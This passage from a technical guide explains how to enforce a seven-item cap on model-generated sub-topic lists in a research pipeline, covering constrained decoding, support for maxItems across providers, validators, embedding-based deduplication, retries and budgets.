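A new model version is the most obvious reason to repeat the test, because a newer model can be worse at some things, as Claude Opus 5 was at counting. Some providers offer a model name that always points to the latest version, so a pipeline's model can change even if its code doesn't. Using a fixed version, where available, prevents this.

The developer should also repeat the test after changing the prompt, the sampling settings, the output maximum or the parsing code, and before using the pipeline on a new subject or in another language.

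Repeating the test with 300 calls on different topics is enough to detect a large change. If the violation rate has risen to 1%, the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If it has risen only to 0.1%, the chance is about 26%.

Small differences between two versions are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the old version had no violations in 300 calls and the new one had three in another 300. If the violation rate hadn't changed, all three violations would fall in the newer batch one time in eight. With five violations, that would happen one time in 32.

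Live runs provide further evidence with almost no extra work if the pipeline records the length of every list before changing it. Each planned run adds 57 calls on real topics, and these records may show a change in the usual list length before the next scheduled test.

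## Enforcing the limit and cleaning the list before passing it on

The example pipeline can enforce its cap in two places. The software that runs the model can stop it from writing an eighth item, and ordinary code can check the finished list before the next stage receives it. The first method guarantees the number of items, but not that they are distinct or well chosen, so the pipeline needs the second as well.

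### Blocking the eighth item

*Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a schema. In JSON Schema, the usual language for such schemas, `maxItems` sets the largest number of items a list can have and `minItems` the smallest. With `maxItems` set to 7, generation works like this:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what text can come next.
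2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar, including the number of items so far.
3. After each of the first six items, the grammar permits a comma, which leads to another item, or a closing bracket. The model's probabilities decide between them.
4. After the seventh item, the software sets the probability of a comma to zero. Apart from spaces and line breaks, only the closing bracket remains.

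Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to a comma and 20% to a closing bracket after the seventh item. Without the constraint, four calls in five would continue to an eighth item, but with it none do. Because the software counts the items, the limit holds even when the model strongly tends to continue or has lost count.

Large limits can cause trouble if the software uses a state machine, which needs separate states for "three items so far", "four items so far" and so on. The number of states multiplies if the items are objects with several fields. *Known Limitations*, part of the notes for the community-written library ai-sdk-provider-gemini-cli, describes Google's Gemini service rejecting schemas that produce "too many states". A cap of seven short strings should be far too small to cause this problem.

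`minItems` blocks the closing bracket until the list has the minimum number of items. A minimum of seven would make the model pad its lists for narrow topics, so the example pipeline should leave it at 0 or 1.

### What each provider enforces

Not every provider enforces `maxItems`, and some accept it without enforcing it.

As of August 2026, OpenAI supports `minItems` and `maxItems`, except in fine-tuned models, and returns an error if a strict schema contains anything unsupported. This support is fairly new, and the advice in an earlier thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *"min-" & "maxItems" are not supported in Structured Output*, was to put the limit in the prompt or a field description.

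As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minItems`, with a value of 0 or 1, as the only supported limit on list length. A request that contains `maxItems` gets an error. Many developers will never see that error, because most of Anthropic's software helpers remove the unsupported limit before sending the schema and add it to the field's description as text. The model then receives the cap only as an instruction, which it can ignore.

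The Python helper also checks the reply against the original schema, as does the TypeScript helper for schemas written with the Zod library. The TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas moves the limit into the description but doesn't check the reply, so a list of twelve passes without an error. The Java helper rejects the schema before sending it. A helper that checks the reply can reject a list of twelve only after the model has written it.

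Google Cloud's *Structured output*, as of March 2026, lists `minItems` and `maxItems` as supported but warns that high limits on array length can make a schema too complex. In *500 INTERNAL error when using structured output with large "maxItems"*, Joe1 reported that Gemini requests consistently failed when either number was large, such as a minimum of 100. Someone replied on the forum that the working limit was "usually less than 100 items", but that no official document stated it. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, Arun_Mani reported an error from a schema with a `maxItems` of only 3. The items were objects rather than plain strings, so the cap may not have been the cause.

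Google Cloud also ignores keywords it doesn't support, so a developer who relies on one gets no warning.

Whether a list limit is enforced depends on the host as well as the model. Databricks' *Generate structured outputs* describes a service that accepts schemas in OpenAI's format but does not enforce size limits on lists. A pipeline that moves there from OpenAI could lose its cap even if its schema stays the same.

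| Provider | Enforces `maxItems` while the model writes? | Response to unsupported keywords | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | Error | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | No | Error, unless a helper removes the keyword first | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Yes, but large limits can fail | Ignores them | March 2026 |
| dottxt | Yes | Error | February 2026 |

The last row comes from dottxt's *Provider Comparison*. The company sells structured-output software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its table agrees with the other three companies' documentation on list limits.

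Since support for `maxItems` changes, developers should test it directly. They can set it to 2, write a prompt that asks for ten kinds of fruit, and send the prompt a few times. If any list has more than two items, the provider isn't enforcing the limit.

### Seven fields instead of a list

Where a provider does not enforce `maxItems`, the schema can avoid lists altogether. An object with seven named fields has no room for an eighth item:

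```python
fields = [f"topic_{i}" for i in range(1, 8)]

schema = {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {f: {"type": ["string", "null"]} for f in fields},
    "required": fields,
    "additionalProperties": False,
}
```

Every field has to appear, but its value can be `null`, which means "nothing here". Setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out a field called `topic_8`. After parsing the reply into `data`, the program turns it back into a list and drops the empty places:

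```python
items = [data[f] for f in fields if data[f]]
```

Anthropic allows up to 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, such as "string or null". That is enough for the seven topics and the optional note in which a model can report what it left out. Anthropic also limits the overall complexity of a schema, but a flat object of this size should stay well below those limits. For a cap above 16, the fields can be plain strings, with an empty string in each unused field.

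The same schema should work for OpenAI's fine-tuned models, because it needs neither of the unsupported keywords. OpenAI recommends "string or null" for optional values. Databricks permits this combination of types, and its main limit is 64 keys per schema.

The weakness of this method is that the model may treat all seven empty fields as required. Barali and Paudel found that some models pad a list even when the number in the prompt is only a maximum, and showing seven fields could lead to more padding. The prompt should therefore include an instruction to use `null` once the distinct sub-topics run out. Testing narrow topics, such as the moons of Mars, will show whether the model follows it.

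### What a schema cannot do

A schema that limits a list to seven items ends it after the first seven the model writes, which may not be the best seven. If the model would have put the most important cause of reef decline eighth, the list will omit it.

It also can't prevent near-duplicates. JSON Schema's `uniqueItems` keyword forbids only exact repeats, so it would allow both "ocean warming" and "rising sea temperatures" in the same list. According to dottxt, none of the four providers in its comparison supports the keyword.

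Enforcing a limit on the number of items can't stop a model from combining several topics in one item. dottxt recommends limiting each item too, such as by setting a maximum length, which would make this harder, but Anthropic does not enforce string lengths.

A truncated reply or a refusal can break the schema. If the model reaches the output maximum, the JSON stops partway through. If the model refuses, Anthropic's API returns the refusal even if it doesn't match the schema, and still uses status code 200, which normally means success. OpenAI's API puts the refusal in a separate field.

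A reply that fits the schema can still be wrong. OpenAI warns that a model may invent content to satisfy a schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return then. In the example pipeline, the model should return an empty list.

### Whether the schema makes the items worse

The cap itself can hardly make the items worse. Blocking tokens could lower quality by forcing a model into text it would not otherwise have written, but `maxItems` blocks nothing until the seventh item is complete. The seven items are therefore the ones the model would have written in that format without the cap.

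The format as a whole might affect quality, but there is little evidence for this. Databricks warns that heavily nested schemas lower quality and recommends flatter ones. Google Cloud warns that repeating the schema in the prompt can lower quality. Neither company gives measurements, and both warnings concern schemas or prompts more complicated than a flat list of seven strings needs.

On Anthropic's models, the grammar does not apply to the reasoning before the answer, so a model can still draft and compare sub-topics before it writes the list. A developer worried about quality can run the same 40 test topics with and without the schema, and have someone rate the lists without knowing which ones used the schema.

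### The validator, step by step

A *validator* is ordinary code that checks a reply before the next stage receives it. For the example pipeline, it should work in this order:

1. **Check why generation stopped.** Anthropic's API reports "refusal" or "max_tokens" when something went wrong. In OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, the equivalents are a filled refusal field and the reason "length", and "content_filter" means that a filter interrupted the reply. This check comes first because a cut-off list can look complete after a program has repaired its brackets.
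2. **Parse the reply** and confirm that it has the expected fields.
3. **Count the items** and record the number before changing anything.
4. **Merge near-duplicates.**
5. **Decide** what to do with the items that are left.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 distinct items | Accept |
| 8 or more, on the first level of the tree | Rank, then cut to 7 |
| 8 or more, on a lower level | Cut to the first 7 |
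| No items | Research the topic itself and don't divide it further |
| Reply cut off, or not valid JSON | Retry |
| Refusal | Skip the topic and flag it for a person |
| First call of the run still fails after retries | Stop the run |

Ranking takes another model call, which is more worthwhile on the first level than on the third. A wrong choice on the first level wastes 49 research calls ($24.50), while one on the third wastes a single call ($0.50).

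To rank the items, the program numbers them and asks the model to return the numbers of the seven most important. It then checks that the reply contains seven different numbers from the list. If it doesn't, the program can use the first seven items instead.

The usual advice, which Anthropic also gives, is to retry a cut-off reply with a higher output maximum. This can backfire when the number of items is limited. Seven sub-topics with descriptions need about 420 tokens, so a reply that reached a 1,000-token maximum was probably far too long, and raising the maximum might only produce a longer one. If the schema already limits the number of items, the more likely cause is a single overlong description.

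### Deciding which items are repeats

The check that takes the least compute ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, and merges items that are then identical. It merges "Coral disease" with "coral disease." but misses every reworded pair in the coral list.

To catch those, programs often use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists by their *cosine similarity*. To compute it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two unrelated ones score around 0.

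Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* to remove repeated exam questions that models had written from textbooks. Their program went through each chapter's questions in order and discarded any whose similarity to a question it had already kept was above 0.90.

Here is the same test on two items from the coral list, with made-up embeddings of only three numbers:

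- "ocean warming" = (2, 2, 1), which has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3
- "rising sea temperatures" = (2, 1, 2), which also has length 3
- similarity = (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) ÷ (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

The score is just under 0.90, so the program keeps both items, although they are the same topic. Suppose that "ocean acidification" is (6, 3, 2), which has length 7. Its similarity to "ocean warming" is 20/21, or about 0.95, so the program merges two different causes of reef decline. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would merge the first pair, but the program would still merge the second. No threshold handles both pairs correctly, because the pair that should be merged has the lower score.

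Real embeddings make both kinds of error too, and how often depends on the embedding model and the type of text. Islam and colleagues compared whole questions together with their correct answers. A two-word topic gives the embedding model much less text, so the pipeline should compare each sub-topic's name and description together. It should also choose its threshold from a sample of pairs that a person has labelled, instead of reusing 0.90.

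The results also show why a rule in the prompt isn't enough. Each prompt included the questions already accepted for that chapter, a broad definition of duplicates, and an instruction to avoid them. The filter still removed 151 of about 2,000 accepted questions, including about 13% of those in corporate finance and 3% in machine learning. Experts who reviewed a sample of the final questions found no duplicates, but this is weak evidence that none remained, because a random tenth of the questions would include both members of a given duplicate pair only about 1% of the time.

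### A second opinion on close cases

A program can ask a language model which pairs above the threshold to merge, instead of merging them all. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes a pipeline that does this and resembles a much larger version of the example tree. GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article, the links in it became the subjects of new articles, and the process repeated until the model had written about a million.

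New subjects went through three filters. The first merged names that differed only in details such as capitals and punctuation, which reduced 12.5 million candidates to 2.3 million. The second used a model to remove subjects too general for an article, such as "engineer". The third looked for existing subjects with a similarity above 0.90. If it found one, a model compared the opening words of both articles and decided whether they were about the same thing. This let the pipeline merge "Deutschland" with "Germany" and keep Apple the company separate from apple the fruit.

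The third filter rejected about 534,000 subjects, and in 97.6% of these cases the model had confirmed a duplicate. That percentage counts the model's own judgments, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also inspected a sample of merges by hand and found fewer than 2% arguable, which is better evidence. They don't report how many duplicates scored below 0.90 and never reached the model.

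The first filter made errors that the model could not correct. The program merged Dresden in Germany with a Dresden in the United States before the comparison because their names are identical. The example tree could have the same problem if "disease" appeared under both corals and fish. Storing each topic with its parent, as in "coral reef decline > disease", avoids this.

A lower threshold sends more pairs to the model and so misses fewer duplicates. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) used a threshold of 0.5 with a different embedding model. Its pipeline had GPT-4 suggest topics for a collection of documents, then showed it similar pairs, five at a time, and asked it to merge the near-duplicates. The pipeline also deleted topics that had come up only a few times.

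These two steps reduced a list of 79 topics from US congressional bills to 24, and a list of 31 from Wikipedia to 22. Human annotators found no repeats in either final list. But they had classed only about three of the 79 topics (3.8%) as repeats, so most of the 55 that disappeared were not duplicates in their view. Many more were too narrow or too broad. The steps also lost one real topic, culture, which applied to just 23 of the 32,661 bills.

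The list also has to be short enough to merge. When Pham and colleagues had the much weaker Mistral-7B suggest the topics, it produced 1,418, too many to fit into one prompt in the next step.

Embeddings may be unnecessary for a single list in the example pipeline, because twelve items form only 66 pairs and one model call can compare them all. Embeddings are more useful for finding repeats between branches, since 343 third-level topics form 58,653 pairs. The program can quickly compute the similarity of every pair and send only the closest pairs to a model.

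When it is unclear whether two items are duplicates, the choice should depend on the consequences of each error. Keeping a duplicate at the third level wastes $0.50, while a wrong merge loses a topic without anyone noticing, so it is better to keep both. At the first level, keeping a duplicate wastes $24.50, so the pair is worth checking more carefully.

### Merge first, then cut

The order of these two steps changes the result. If the validator first merges duplicates among the twelve coral items, the five rewordings disappear and seven distinct topics remain, so it doesn't need to cut any to meet the limit.

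If the pipeline cuts the list before merging duplicates, it keeps ocean warming, rising sea temperatures, ocean acidification, falling seawater pH, overfishing, excessive fishing pressure and polluted runoff. Merging these leaves four topics. The cut has removed coral disease, coastal construction and outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish from the model's list.

The loss grows with each level of the tree. If every list follows this pattern, merging first produces 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 distinct third-level topics, while cutting first produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The run that cuts first costs only $32 and appears to have succeeded.

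This creates a problem for constrained decoding, because a schema with `maxItems` set to 7 always cuts the list before the validator can merge near-duplicates. If tests show that near-duplicates are common, the schema should allow more items, perhaps twelve, while the prompt still asks for at most seven. The schema then only prevents very long lists, and the validator enforces the cap of seven after merging. With the fixed-field method, twelve fields still fit within Anthropic's limit of 16.

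The looser limit may lead to longer lists, because some providers also give the model a description of the schema, but a few extra lines cost very little compared with research calls. If tests show few near-duplicates, a limit of seven in the schema is simpler.

### Retry or cut

Retrying looks very effective in theory. If a model breaks the cap in 5% of calls and the attempts are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Across the 57 planned list calls, 0.7% of runs would contain a list that failed all three attempts.

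But a prompt that fails once tends to fail again, as Vasileva's repeated attempts and Verma's unfinished runs both showed. Suppose 90% of topics never cause a violation and the other 10% cause a violation half the time. The violation rate is still 5%, but the chance that three attempts all fail is now 10% × 0.5³, or 1.25%. This is a hundred times the rate if failures were independent, and 51% of runs would contain at least one list that failed all three attempts.

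Cutting a list always brings it within the limit on the first try, without another model call. It may drop a better item than the ones it keeps, but ranking the items first can largely prevent this. The validator should therefore cut lists that are too long and save retries for replies that code can't repair, such as invalid JSON.

A retry is more likely to succeed if the prompt changes. In Islam and colleagues' pipeline, a second model explained what was wrong with a rejected question, and the first model had up to three attempts to fix it. This fixed 116 questions, while eight still failed and were discarded. The published totals leave another 66 unaccounted for, so the true success rate may be lower. Pham and colleagues also told the model what kind of error it had made, and resolved every invalid topic assignment within their limit of ten retries.

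Neither study retried lists that were too long. For those, the equivalent message would be "Your list had 12 items and the maximum is 7."

### Safeguards in later stages

Later stages should have their own protections, because the validator can have bugs too, and someone may add a stage that bypasses it.

Each item should get an identifier as soon as the program parses it, before any merging. Merging changes items' positions, so any stage that matches results to topics by position would match them to the wrong topics. An identifier such as "3.5.2", for the second item under the fifth item under the third, stays the same after merging and shows where the topic came from.

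If a stage returns labels from a fixed set, the program should ignore capitalization when it compares them. Anthropic warns that a model can capitalize a label differently from the schema without triggering an error.

The pipeline also needs a hard budget. LLMpedia has configurable maximums for depth and the number of articles. For the example tree, the budget could be three levels, 343 research calls and about 70 list calls, including 13 for retries. The code that starts each call should check the budget so no stage can bypass it.

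A limit on the total number of research calls is not enough, because the first few topics can use all of them. Suppose the limit is 343 calls, the validator fails, every list has twelve items, and the pipeline works through the third level in order. Each first-level topic then has 144 third-level items below it. The first 288 calls go to "ocean warming" and "rising sea temperatures", which are the same topic, and the remaining 55 go to part of "ocean acidification", leaving none for overfishing. A separate budget of 49 calls for each of the first seven topics would prevent one topic from using calls meant for the others.

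When branches run at the same time, two of them can add the same topic before either has checked for the other's. LLMpedia prevents this by making the final check and the addition a single step that only one process can perform at a time. If two branches propose "sediment", the second finds it already added.

The program also needs a rule for candidates it fails to check. LLMpedia drops any candidate that a stage can't process after all its retries, which keeps unchecked material out but can also discard many candidates. When Llama 3.3 70B ran the pipeline, about 270,000 candidates, nearly half of everything the second filter rejected, were dropped because the model's decisions were unreadable. Saeed and Razniewski could see this because their pipeline logged the reason for each rejection.

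For every list, the example pipeline should likewise save the original reply, the reason generation stopped, the first count, each merge with its similarity score, and each item it cut. If someone asks why the report on coral reefs never mentions starfish, the log will show whether the model left them out or the validator removed them.
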